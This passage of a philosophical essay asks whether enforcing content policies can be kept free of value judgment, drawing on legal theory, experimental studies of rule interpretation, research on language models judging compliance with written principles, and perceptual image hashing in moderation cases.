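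If Fuller is right, a rule's words are not enough at any stage of enforcement. Finding the rule's purpose also takes some value judgment, on Fuller's view. Schauer points out that Fuller meant the purpose a reasonable person would see a reasonable law as serving, not whatever the drafters had in mind. A reviewer can't identify that purpose without some opinion about what is reasonable.

Schauer replies that the truck poses a problem only because everyone already knows it is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought the rule applied. So the words must have some meaning before anyone asks about the rule's purpose. Fuller's examples show that following the words can produce a silly result, but premise two requires only that they produce some result. I find this convincing for the truck and the sleeping passenger, but it doesn't help with the penumbra,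 where Hart himself thought the words don't settle whether a rule applies.

In 1983 Hart conceded that a legal system might draw the line between core and penumbra by a rule's purpose or its makers' intentions instead of its language. Schauer thinks the remaining disagreement is partly about whether reading for purpose is a necessary feature of law, as Fuller thought, or an optional one. If it is optional, someone has to choose whether to read a content policy that way.

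### Rules for applying rules

Adding rules about how to apply an unclear rule cannot fully settle its application. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the classic argument for this. In its example, a pupil who has been taught to add two writes the series 2, 4, 6 correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can give him a further rule that explains what "the same way" means, but he can misunderstand that rule too. Any course of action can be made to fit a rule under some interpretation, so interpretations alone never determine what the rule requires.

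Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show this grasp, which they learn by training, in what they call obeying the rule or going against it in particular cases. A moderation team likewise moves from interpretation to training when it adds a note on what "because of their religion" means, then a note on that note, and eventually has new reviewers study a hundred decided examples.

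Strictly speaking, no text settles its own application. But this argument doesn't by itself refute the separation claim, because it applies equally to a 500-character limit, and reviewers who have been trained to count characters can do so without making a value judgment. Wittgenstein does show that premise two has to be about the text together with the training that surrounds it. If the training for "dehumanizing" teaches reviewers to notice what degrades people, as McDowell would expect, it passes on an evaluation that may not appear in the policy. The rule-writers can claim that evaluation as their own only if they, rather than an outside contractor, chose the training examples.

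### The case for going by the words

In *Authority, Law, and Morality* (1985), Joseph Raz argued that it must be possible to identify what the law requires from social facts, such as what a legislature enacted, without moral argument. He compared the law to an arbitrator. Two people who disagree about what is fair ask an arbitrator to decide, and agree to follow the decision instead of their own opinions. The decision is useless to them if they can find out what it is only by working out what would be fair, which is the question they could not settle.

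The argument applies readily to content policy. Users disagree about which insults a service should tolerate, and the policy is supposed to settle that question for practical purposes. If reviewers have to reconsider the question to work out what the policy forbids, the company has settled little by writing it.

Raz thought that the law has a gap where its sources give no answer, and that a judge who fills the gap with moral argument is making new law. A law that tells judges to apply a moral standard likewise leaves the decision to them. Schauer notes that philosophers of this school might say such a judge is no longer "doing law" at all. The separation claim could be defended in the same way, by saying that a reviewer who decides how much contempt is too much is writing the policy rather than enforcing it. But this would make the claim true by definition, without changing who makes the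 decision or whether the post is removed.

Schauer defends following a rule's words even when they give a bad answer. Sometimes, he writes, we have to accept a bad result so that judges, bureaucrats or police officers can't modify a rule to suit what they think best, perhaps mistakenly. Such results can be very bad. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889, Elmer Palmer had murdered his grandfather and stood to inherit under his will. Majority and dissent agreed that the statute, read literally, gave Palmer the property, but the court refused to let him have it.

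Most people are glad that the court in *Riggs* departed from the statute's text, so a defender of formalism, the policy of following a rule's text even where it seems wrong, has to address the case. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) summarizes the reasons Schauer gave for formalism in earlier work. Formalist decisions are quicker and cheaper. They may also be better on the whole, because officials who look for the best result in every case will often get it wrong. And people who disagree about morality can still know what a clear rule expects of them. These reasons are stronger for moderation than for appeals courts. The judges in *Riggs* had time to argue and published their reasons, while a contractor has a few seconds per post and no audience for their reasoning. If thousands of reviewers each corrected the policy where they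 thought it foolish, their corrections would be inconsistent.

### What precision costs

Schauer calls a rule overinclusive when its text covers conduct that does not harm the rule's purpose, and underinclusive when it misses conduct that does. Struchiner and colleagues illustrate both with a man who bans shoes in his apartment to keep the floor clean. His rule prohibits a friend from trying on a brand-new pair but allows another friend to enter after walking barefoot through mud. He could instead ban "anything that dirties the floor", but then he would have to inspect every visitor.

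Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. In *Rules versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) located the difference in when the law gets its content. Lawmakers who set a speed limit, which is a rule, decide in advance how fast is too fast, whereas a ban on driving at an excessive speed, which is a standard, leaves a court to decide afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write but less to apply, so the case for a rule gets stronger as the conduct it covers becomes more common. Suppose that a precise rule takes a policy team 400 hours to write and a reviewer 10 seconds to apply, and that a standard takes 20 hours and 60 seconds. The rule saves 50 seconds per post, so it makes up for the extra 380 hours after 27,360 posts, which takes less than three days at 66,000 posts a week.

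Kaplow also thought that lawyers exaggerate how badly rules fit their purposes, because they tend to compare a simple rule with a complicated standard. A rule can have many exceptions, and an official can apply a standard crudely. In principle, a team can make a rule fit its purpose as closely as it likes by adding exceptions, but it has to foresee the cases, and reviewers have to remember the exceptions.

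Wherever the team stops, it accepts that some harmless posts will come down and some harmful ones will stay up. As with the crude list of comparisons, the rule-writers can make this value judgment before enforcement begins, so it is compatible with the moderate version of the separation claim. But the usual performance measures don't show it. A system could enforce the crude list with perfect accuracy while removing thousands of posts like the one about nightingales, and only somebody who compared the removals with the list's purpose would notice.

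### Text against purpose in experiments

Hart and Fuller each relied on the reader's sense of what counts as breaking a rule. Struchiner and colleagues tested that sense in four studies, mostly on Brazilians. In the first, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who had banned dogs because one had annoyed the customers. Ninety percent said that a customer broke the rule by bringing in a dog so quiet that people mistook it for a toy. Only 27 percent said so of a robot dog, though participants thought it more of a nuisance than the quiet dog. Forty-eight percent said a customer broke the rule by bringing in a guide dog.

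The second study tested four rules, including Hart's vehicle rule and Fuller's station rule, on 200 volunteers. The probability that they judged an act a violation was 0.62 when it broke only the text and 0.22 when it defeated only the purpose. *Understanding rule enforcement using drift diffusion models* (Engelmann, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly the same rates, 65 and 26 percent, from a timed experiment with 119 people. Their median response time was about 2.3 seconds when text and purpose agreed, and 2.7 to 3.0 seconds when they conflicted. They also leaned toward finding a violation from the start, as did a second group who were asked whether the person had complied.

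These results count against Fuller's claim that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without consulting its purpose. But they don't show that text alone decides, since in about a third of the answers participants found no violation where someone had plainly done what the words forbade. The preference for text also depended on what else the researchers asked. In the fourth study, which had 364 participants, those who were not asked whether the person was morally blameworthy rated the two kinds of case almost equally as violations, at 3.46 for text and 3.54 for purpose on a seven-point scale. Those who were asked gave ratings of 4.58 for text and 3.45 for purpose.

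Struchiner and colleagues offer two explanations. People may think a rule consists of both its text and its purpose, and focus on the text once a separate question lets them judge the morality. Or they may think a rule is only its text, but let their moral feelings interfere unless they can express them elsewhere. On either explanation, a reviewer who can choose only "violation" or "allowed" may be choosing partly to express disapproval. Adding a third option, "objectionable but allowed", might make reviewers' decisions follow the text more closely, although none of these studies involved content moderation.

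Training and incentives seem to matter too. In *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, which covers studies with 5,794 participants across 15 countries, Hannikainen (2022) reports that most people favored the letter of a rule over its spirit, and that legal experts did so more strongly than others. Pairs of players kept closer to the literal meaning when they had an incentive to give matching answers without communicating. A company that wants thousands of reviewers to reach the same answer separately gives them a similar task. It can probably get them to follow the words more closely than ordinary readers would, provided the words have a clear literal meaning.

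### Fifty-six principles and five judges

A language model can apply the same text thousands of times, so one might hope that models would stick to its wording better than people do. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested how much different models agree. They turned 56 principles from the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic published for its Claude models into requirements, such as that a response must "minimize overall threats to humanity". Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether chatbot responses in real conversations met these requirements.

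For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one of the five models dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those principles, this happened in over 85 percent of conversations. One requires a response to clearly recognize a right to equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination, and the other requires it to indicate a desire only for humanity's benefit.

A principle like that can divide the judges because most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with equality. One model may pass a bread recipe because it does no harm to equality, while another may fail it because it does not mention equality. He and colleagues note that the training method for which such principles were written includes no explicit check on whether a principle applies to the situation. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from this gap in the drafting rather than from a deep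 conflict about equality.

To measure disagreement, the researchers used Shannon entropy, which is zero when all the interpreters give the same verdict and rises as they divide more evenly. If *p* is the share of interpreters who give a particular verdict, the entropy is

*D* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts and the result is in bits. Suppose three of the five models find that a response complies and two find that it does not. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so *D* = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.442 + 0.529, or about 0.97 bits. A 4–1 split gives 0.72, and with two possible verdicts the maximum is 1, for an even split. The measure is blind to which side is right. Five models that misread a rule in the same way have an entropy of zero.

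He and colleagues then gave the models 12 instructions for interpreting the principles, based on methods that courts use. These included a narrow reading that keeps to the text and a broad one that follows the purpose. They tested the instructions on 5,000 conversations with the five principles that had divided the models most. For all five, average entropy was highest or nearly highest when the models had no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement over a principle about not making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the one about humanity's benefit.

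Restricting the permitted readings of a rule can raise entropy, although the researchers expected on theoretical grounds that it could only lower entropy or leave it unchanged. If four interpreters agree and one dissents, and a restriction removes three of the four who agree, the remaining two are evenly split and the entropy rises from 0.72 to 1. An instruction helps when it removes the readings that cause the disagreement, and a policy team has to test whether it does.

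Without any instruction, all five models on average favored the broad reading in cases where the narrow and broad instructions led to opposite verdicts. Most favored the narrow reading on a few principles, including one about avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism. A company that doesn't say how to read its policy therefore gets whichever method the model happened to acquire in training.

### Rewriting the rule

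The other remedy is to change the text. For this experiment, He and colleagues turned a single judge model into 12 interpreters by giving it each of the 12 instructions. A smaller model proposed new wordings for the five principles on which these interpreters disagreed most. In one version, the researchers repeatedly kept whichever wording produced the least disagreement. In the other, they trained the smaller model with a reward for agreement among the interpreters and for staying close to the original. They tested the results on 5,000 conversations they had not used in the rewriting.

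| Original principle, in brief | Rewritten principle, in brief | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, independence and property rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
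| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement almost disappeared after quite small edits, which is good evidence that careful drafting can greatly reduce it. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and for these five rewrites most of them saw no substantial change in meaning.

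I doubt that they were right about the first rewrite. A bread recipe does not oppose torture, so it arguably breaks the original principle, but it complies with the new one because it certainly doesn't condone torture. The rewrite has turned a duty to speak against something into a duty not to speak for it. He and colleagues use this same principle to show that rewriting can shift meaning. The second and third rewrites make a similar change. A sensible drafter may well want this change, but it is a decision about what to ask of a speaker, and here it resulted from a search for agreement. The researchers acknowledge that nothing in the procedure checks whether the new rule is what the rule-writers intended. A team can check this by reading the new wording before adopting it, and it then makes the value judgment itself instead of adopting whatever scores best.

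All 12 interpreters were the same model under different instructions, so the experiment also does not show how well the new wordings would work across different models.

### When the policy is long and detailed

Models can disagree about whether a response complies with a policy even when the policy has definitions and examples, unlike Anthropic's single-sentence principles. OpenAI's Model Spec, a long document about how the company's models should behave, has both. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave the full document to three leading models of the time and asked them whether 5,000 responses complied. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem, or could not rule one out, in 48.1 percent of the responses, compared with 35.5 percent for OpenAI's o3 and 36.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Depending on the pair, two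 models agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 percent of the responses.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Across the three models, about 40 percent of verdicts were "problem" verdicts, so judges answering at random at that rate would agree 52 percent of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). The actual average was 72 percent, which gives a kappa of (0.72 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.42, the figure that Zhang and colleagues report and call moderate.

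According to the researchers, most of the disagreements came from interpreting the document differently, and few came from carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the response provided one. o3 passed the response because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because omitting well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. The document requires accuracy, but its text evidently did not settle for these two models whether an omission can make a response inaccurate. No model was consistently the strictest, so adjusting for severity would not have removed the disagreement.

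In other cases, the document's principles seemed to conflict. One is to assume that users have good intentions, and another is to restrict dangerous information. When a request could come from a researcher or from somebody planning harm, either complying or refusing may break one of them. A longer policy has more room for such conflicts, and a reviewer has to decide which principle matters more unless the policy ranks them.

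Zhang and colleagues built their test cases to force a choice between values, so models would presumably agree more often on ordinary requests. Newer models may also agree more often. But if that is because their developers trained them in similar ways, their agreement would depend partly on the training and not only on the written rules, as Wittgenstein's argument would suggest.

### Choosing how to read

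A policy team that tells its reviewers to follow the text favors predictability and gives them little power, while a team that tells them to follow the purpose favors a closer fit with the policy's aims and has to trust them. Each team accepts a different set of bad results. Schauer treats the choice as a question of "role morality", meaning what a judge's job is when the rule gives a poor answer. Choosing an interpretive method is therefore a value choice. The list of 12 methods that He and colleagues present reflects, by their own description, "subjective choices".

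The team can make this choice in advance, for example by telling reviewers to read the rule narrowly. How much that settles depends on which method the team picks. Reviewers told to follow a rule's purpose still have to work out what that purpose is. A silent electric car may enter the park if the rule exists to keep it quiet, but not if it exists for safety. Even a stated purpose is not always enough. Struchiner and colleagues point out that an ambulance makes the park more dangerous for the people walking there, so a rule meant purely for their safety would exclude it, though almost everyone would let it in. A reviewer who lets the ambulance in goes beyond the rule's purpose and judges what is best overall.

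Following the text leaves reviewers less to decide in the core but gives them no guidance in the penumbra. The team can add a default, such as "If the policy does not clearly forbid a post, leave it up." Every post then has an answer, and the rule-writers have chosen in advance to accept missed violations in doubtful cases. This seems to me the best reply a defender of the second premise can give. Its weak point is the word "clearly". Schauer observes that the boundary between the core and the penumbra is itself fuzzy, and reviewers will disagree about which cases are doubtful.

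The team could replace that judgment with a count, and leave a post up unless all three reviewers independently find a violation. The default would then need no interpretation. But the count measures whether the reviewers agree, and they can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the text. Three residents tired of the festival traffic might leave the locust post up without hesitation, while three pilgrims might take it down.

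## Checks that need no interpretation

Some checks leave reviewers nothing to disagree about. A program can enforce a 500-character limit by counting characters. It can block links to a banned website by comparing the addresses in a post with a list, and a keyword filter does the same with words. These checks are the best case for the separation claim because they seem to satisfy all four premises. The policy team still has to decide whether an emoji is one character and whether a shortened link to a banned site counts, but it can write these rules before the first post arrives.

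A length limit is itself the rule being enforced, but a keyword filter usually stands in for a rule about something else. A service that filtered the word "locusts" to stop insults to pilgrims would also block farmers' warnings and the newspaper's report on harassment. A filter also couldn't enforce Facebook's policy on "kalar", because the word is spelled the same whether or not it is used as a slur. In both cases the filter correctly finds the word on its list, so any mistake is in choosing that word as a substitute for the rule.

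### Matching files

Lists of forbidden images work in a similar way. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, explains the method in *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022). A hash function turns a file into a short string, called a hash, and always gives the same string for the same file. A service stores the hashes of forbidden files in a database, then computes the hash of each upload and checks whether the database contains it. With a cryptographic hash function, changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so a match means, for practical purposes, that the two files are identical.

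Anyone can defeat exact matching by saving the picture in another format. Perceptual hash functions address this by giving similar hashes to pictures that look similar. In Ofcom's simplified example, a program converts a picture to gray, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid, and writes 1 or 0 for each square depending on whether it is brighter or darker than average. To compare two pictures, the program counts the positions where their hashes differ. The first hash below is Ofcom's, and the other two are hypothetical.

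| Picture | Hash | Differing bits |
|---|---|---|
| The listed picture | 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011 | 0 |
| A copy with a logo in one corner | 01000 01010 01010 01110 11000 | 3 |
| An unrelated picture | 01100 01011 00010 01111 10011 | 4 |

If the program treats three or fewer differing bits as a match, it catches the copy and ignores the unrelated picture. A cut-off of two misses the copy, and a cut-off of four also matches the unrelated picture.

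Two random hashes of this length would differ at 12 or 13 positions on average, so a distance of four would rarely occur by chance, but real pictures are not random. *MONET* (2026), which describes how its developers removed duplicates from a large image collection, reports that a common 64-bit hash placed unrelated pictures only one bit apart. One such group included a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, all small objects on a plain background. Ofcom explains that the method compares images, not the things in them, so similar photographs of two different hamburgers may match.

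Meta's image-matching function, PDQ, reduces each image to 256 bits. Unrelated images differ in 128 of those bits on average, and PDQ's developers recommend treating a difference of 30 or fewer as a match. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry tested it on 225,887 images from Australian police investigations in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019). At the recommended cut-off, it matched 99.96 percent of copies saved in a new format but missed just over half of those with a large, opaque logo. Cropping less than 5 percent of an image could also prevent a match.

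A looser cut-off catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures. In one comparison in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), loosening PDQ's cut-off raised detection of altered images from 48.1 to 55.9 percent and the false-match rate from 0.5 to 9.6 percent. Most users of such systems have preferred strict cut-offs. *PIXELMOD* (2024), a system for finding misleading images on Twitter, uses a looser one to catch more copies, then discards false matches by comparing any text in the pictures. Someone has to decide which error matters more, but they can decide once, before the system runs.

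### Values behind a check and values inside it

*Introduction to Content Moderation*, a set of teaching materials from Northeastern University, argues that "No system of content organization can be neutral", because its designers choose what to allow according to their own goals and priorities. This is true even of the 500-character limit, which presumably exists because someone wanted to discourage long posts. But the argument is about why a check exists, while the claim that enforcement can be separated from value judgment depends mostly on whether anyone makes a value judgment when running the check.

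One way to tell whether a check involves a value judgment is to imagine someone with the opposite values doing it. A clerk who thought it outrageous to ban a certain picture would still count the same number of differing bits. But a reviewer who thought war photography had no worthwhile purpose might well reach different verdicts about which photographs are gratuitous. By this test, exact matching involves no value judgment, and neither does perceptual matching once someone has set the cut-off.

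Computer engineers have built systems around a similar distinction. An operating system shares a computer's processors and memory among programs, so something must decide which program goes first. In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed an operating system called Hydra to leave such decisions, which they called policy, to ordinary, replaceable programs. The core of the system, or kernel, would supply only the mechanism for carrying them out. Wulf, Levin and Pierson's *Overview of the Hydra Operating System Development* presents this as an admission that the designers could not foresee every use of the machine. A kernel with its own policy on sharing resources would have prevented users from choosing another.

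The separation was incomplete from the start. Levin and colleagues described the kernel in 1975 as consisting "(almost) entirely" of mechanisms, with only enough policy to settle competing requests fairly. Wulf (1981), in *HYDRA/C.mmp*, calls the principle a compromise. The kernel could not rely on users' programs, which might be faulty or malicious, and calling them for every decision would have taken too long. A policy program therefore set each process's priority and the length of its turn, and the kernel applied those settings by itself until it next handed back control. Wulf calls this mechanism a "parametrized policy".

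Image matching fits that description well. A company supplies the list, the cut-off and the action to take, and the same software would remove pictures of child abuse for one owner and cartoons mocking the police for another. The arrangement exists for a similar reason, since nobody can ask a policy team about every upload. Hydra's scheduler also passes the test of the clerk with opposite values. Its designers built their idea of fairness into it, but it could give each process its turn without any further judgment about what was fair.

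The comparison fails because the two mechanisms receive different inputs. A priority is already a number, so Hydra's scheduler could use it without interpretation. Matching software can't enforce a rule containing the word "dehumanizing" until someone has looked at pictures and decided which ones to list. The mechanism also limits which policies a company can choose. Hydra required all its users to accept one basic scheme for protecting their data from each other, and software that compares only pictures can't enforce a rule that depends on the caption.

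### What enters the list

When reviewers decide that an image breaks a policy, Meta can store the image's hash in a list called a Media Matching Service bank and act on every match. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a case in which Meta concluded that an AI-generated image of a woman broke its bullying and harassment policy, then added the image to a bank. "Harassment" is a thick term, and on most theories of such terms that decision involved an evaluation. After that, the software could find copies by matching hashes, which doesn't require interpreting the term.

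An image bank spreads a wrong decision as efficiently as a right one. The Oversight Board, which can overturn Meta's moderation decisions, describes an example in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon version of the national police crest. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with a motto that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed the cartoon because it matched an image in a bank meant for content related to criminal organizations. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different policy, against inciting violence. Meta accepted that the cartoon had broken neither policy only after the Board took the case.

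Meta had also removed other users' posts of the same cartoon. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 won, but each successful appeal restored only one post and left the image in the bank. The number of successful appeals alerted Meta's engineers, but they had still not removed the image a month later. Meta did not allow the Board to publish the total number of removals.

The software matched the images correctly, since Meta told the Board that the posts it removed were identical to the banked image. A reviewer made the mistake of adding the cartoon to the bank, and Meta's requirement that two reviewers agree did not prevent it. The case also provides little evidence about hidden values. The Board did not blame unclear rules, and listing a cartoon that criticizes the police under criminal organizations is so odd that carelessness seems a more likely explanation than politics.

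The case counts against the weakest form of the separation claim, which is that people keep authority over enforcement. People overruled this system 210 times, and it kept using the same entry. Meta can fix this, and its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* reports that the company began building ways to send such images back for review, including a "hygiene sweep" based on appeals. Lists of illegal material are harder to correct. Ofcom points out that keeping the original images may be a crime, and without them nobody can easily check why a hash is on the list.

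### What a match cannot excuse

In 2016, the Norwegian author Tom Egeland posted seven photographs that he said had changed the history of warfare. One was "The Terror of War", Nick Ut's picture of a naked girl, Kim Phuc, running from a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook removed it and later suspended Egeland. When the newspaper *Aftenposten* reported this and included the picture, Facebook told it to remove or blur the image. The Quint quotes the rule that Facebook cited, which banned photographs of fully nude genitalia, buttocks or female breasts and mentioned no exceptions. Index on Censorship's *Facebook undermines media freedom by removing Vietnam war photo* (2016) reports that the editor, Espen Egil Hansen, had less than 24 hours before Facebook deleted the post itself. Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook also removed many copies that supporters had posted, including one from Norway's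 prime minister.

In an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Facebook Censored One of the Most Well-Known Photos of War*, Hansen complained of rules that "don't distinguish between child pornography and famous war photographs". He was right, and someone who believes enforcement can be separated from value judgment could agree with him. The girl in the photograph is naked, and a reviewer needed no view about war or journalism to see that. Facebook enforced the rule as it had quoted it, so the fault lay with the people who wrote it without an exception.

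Facebook soon restored the photograph. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, told the prime minister that a picture's historical importance sometimes matters more than keeping nudity off the service. If the rule includes this exception, a reviewer has to judge how important each photograph is, so the check is no longer mechanical.

The company could avoid that by listing the photograph as permitted. Meta told the Oversight Board that a bank can ignore images that reviewers have cleared, as well as delete those they have found to break the rules. This works for "The Terror of War" because it is now well known, but a similar photograph will not be on the list until someone decides that it matters. The exemption would also cover a copy posted with a caption jeering at the girl, because the file is the same. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* makes a broader objection to automated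 checks, that whether a post is an offense at all can depend on facts from outside the platform.

Matching therefore suits material that hardly any context would excuse. In 2022, Ofcom knew of shared databases for only three kinds of content: child sexual abuse, terrorism and intimate images posted without consent. Child abuse images fit best, since it is hard to think of a good reason to post one. Terrorist videos fit less well because news reports sometimes need to show them. Nobody can tell from an intimate image whether the person in it agreed to its being posted, so the StopNCII database relies on victims to supply the material. Ofcom thought that databases for fraudulent advertisements or pictures promoting drugs were feasible too. None of these databases would catch a new picture, and matching would also miss a resident who insults the pilgrims in new words.

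Even where matching works well, someone must decide how much a match proves. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* would let a service treat some matches as illegal content and remove them at once if it is confident enough in its technology. Otherwise, a match is only a reason to suspect the post and review it.

What happens to the person who posted the material is a separate choice. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), new British laws require platforms to ban users as soon as they share such material. A legislature can make this choice in advance, so that the software only has to apply the rule. But banning someone as a child abuser because of a false match could ruin their life, whereas hiding their photograph of a coffee mug is only a nuisance. A matching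 cut-off loose enough to be useful for removing pictures may therefore be much too loose for banning people.

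## Whether facts about speech can be found without values

The third premise of the separation claim is that the enforcer's own values do not affect what it finds. This is true of hash matching, which only counts differing bits, but moderators often have to work out less clear-cut things, such as whether a user is joking, whether a crowd in a video is threatening anyone, or whether a complaint about a swarm concerns the traffic or the pilgrims. These look like questions of fact, since the answers don't depend on anyone's approval. Some philosophers argue that nobody can settle any question of fact without relying on values. If they are right, the premise seems to fail regardless of which posts a reviewer or classifier examines.

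### Putnam's case against the dichotomy

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made a well-known argument of this kind in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2002). He attacks the idea that every meaningful judgment is either factual or evaluative, and that only the factual ones are open to reason. He still accepts distinguishing facts from values for particular purposes. Putnam thinks ordinary distinctions have a limited range, and nobody is surprised when they don't apply outside it. People can tell day from night, for example, without deciding which of them dusk belongs to.

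His argument about inquiry has roughly four steps:

1. People who choose between hypotheses rely on standards such as coherence, simplicity and plausibility as well as on evidence.
2. To call a hypothesis plausible is to judge how one ought to reason, so it is a value judgment.
3. No value-free procedure can replace these judgments.
4. Findings of fact therefore presuppose values, and facts and values are not two separate classes.

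In support of the third step, Putnam cites Rudolf Carnap, a leader of the logical positivists, who wanted all meaningful language to resemble the language of physics. From the early 1950s, Carnap worked mainly on reducing the choice of hypotheses to an algorithm, but he did not succeed. Nor can anyone justify the standards independently by checking how often simple theories have turned out to be true, because they would have to use the same standards to decide which records of past inquiries to trust. Putnam accepts that this justification is circular but thinks it is "still justification enough for most of us".

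The main objection is that values of inquiry are not moral values. *A split path to a single unified truth*, a sympathetic summary of the book in Times Higher Education, concedes that simplicity is "not yet an ethical value". Putnam agrees that coherence and simplicity serve the aim of describing the world correctly, while justice and compassion serve other aims, but he denies that this difference makes ethics less objective than science.

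Putnam's argument therefore weakens the separation claim less than it first appears to. It refutes the strict conclusion that enforcement contains no value judgment, because preferring the better-supported reading of a post means ranking one reading above another. But hardly anyone who wants to keep values out of enforcement worries about a preference for good evidence. A pilgrim and a resident can both look for the simplest explanation of the locust post without letting their opinion of pilgrims affect the answer.

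Plausibility is more troublesome than simplicity because a reading is plausible only relative to what the reader already believes. Putnam includes the "preservation of past doctrine" among the standards of inquiry. A pilgrim who has had insults shouted at her from windows will expect contempt, while a resident who has sat behind the procession for an hour will expect a complaint about traffic. Both may apply the standard conscientiously and reach different conclusions. What people believe about a group often depends partly on whether they like it, so moral attitudes can affect a finding even when the standard has no moral content, though whether they do is a question for experiments.

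### Mixed claims

Values enter more directly when researchers study something whose definition includes a value. Psychologists report, for example, that people with long commutes have lower well-being. They can test this with surveys, but first they have to decide whether well-being consists of pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life or functioning well. Alexandrova calls such statements "mixed claims" in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential (about what is good for a person), political or aesthetic value judgment. Valuing simplicity or coherence doesn't make a claim mixed, so the objection to Putnam does not apply here.

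"Warnings reduce toxic comments" is a mixed claim if "toxic" implies that a comment is bad. A verdict on one post is not a statistical claim, but Alexandrova says measures can be mixed too, and a toxicity score would be one.

In 1961 the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed a way to keep such values out of science. He distinguished appraising, which means endorsing an ideal and judging whether something meets it, from estimating, which means judging how far something has the features the ideal specifies. Alexandrova turns this distinction into a method for rewriting mixed claims as conditional ones. For example, a company could report that *if* "toxic" means rude and likely to drive someone away, warnings reduce toxic comments. Someone who thinks the definition is foolish could still accept the report. This closely resembles the moderate separation claim, on which the rule-writers supply the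 definition and the enforcer checks the rest.

Alexandrova replies that somebody still has to choose the definition. Researchers cannot just adopt the community's view, because communities disagree, and there are too many views to test them all. They could leave the choice to philosophers or elected officials, but value questions keep coming up after the research has begun. A psychologist who defines well-being as authentic happiness soon has to decide what makes happiness authentic. A service that wanted to count how many people rude comments drive away would have to decide whether someone who mutes the thread has left, and whether someone who comes back a week later and posts less often has returned. The answers depend on why it was bad for them to leave.

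Her main complaint is that this division of labor wastes what researchers learn about values from studying facts. Scholars who follow people after a divorce, for instance, come to see it as a chance for growth as well as a loss. Moderators who read thousands of insults presumably learn things about them that a policy team doesn't know. That is a good reason for the team to consult moderators and revise the policy, but it doesn't follow that moderators should each apply their own definition in the meantime.

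Alexandrova does not think that anything goes once values are in the definition. She accepts a version of impartiality on which, after people have made the value decisions about measures, methods and the required level of proof, moral and political values play no further part in whether a claim is accepted. But this does not protect anyone from a bad definition. Researchers may impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or may not notice that they have chosen a view at all. She proposes three rules to prevent this:

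- Researchers should state the values that their measures presuppose.
- They should check whether a result holds under rival definitions. If warnings reduce rude comments, attacks on religious groups and the number of people who leave, nobody has to settle which of these "toxic" means.
- Where the definition does change the result, they should consult the people it affects. Between 2010 and 2012, Britain's Office for National Statistics asked the public whether its proposed measures of national well-being were complete and well balanced.

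She admits that such consultation is expensive and may not work. It would be even harder for a service with users in a hundred countries.

Alexandrova also separates mixed claims from other ways values influence science, including the choice of topics and wishful thinking. Three of these roles matter for content policy. Values can guide the choice of question, as when a company decides to look for insults rather than spelling mistakes. They can be part of how a measure is defined, as when the company decides that an insult is toxic only if it might drive someone away. And they can distort the answer, as when a reviewer who dislikes pilgrims fails to see an insult that meets the definition. Only distortion is plainly a fault, since every investigation requires choosing a question, and a measure of something bad needs some account of what is bad about it.

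### What Perspective measures

The Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, has scored comments for "toxicity" since 2017. News sites use it to help moderate their comment sections, and researchers use it to study online abuse and test language models. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the API handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool.

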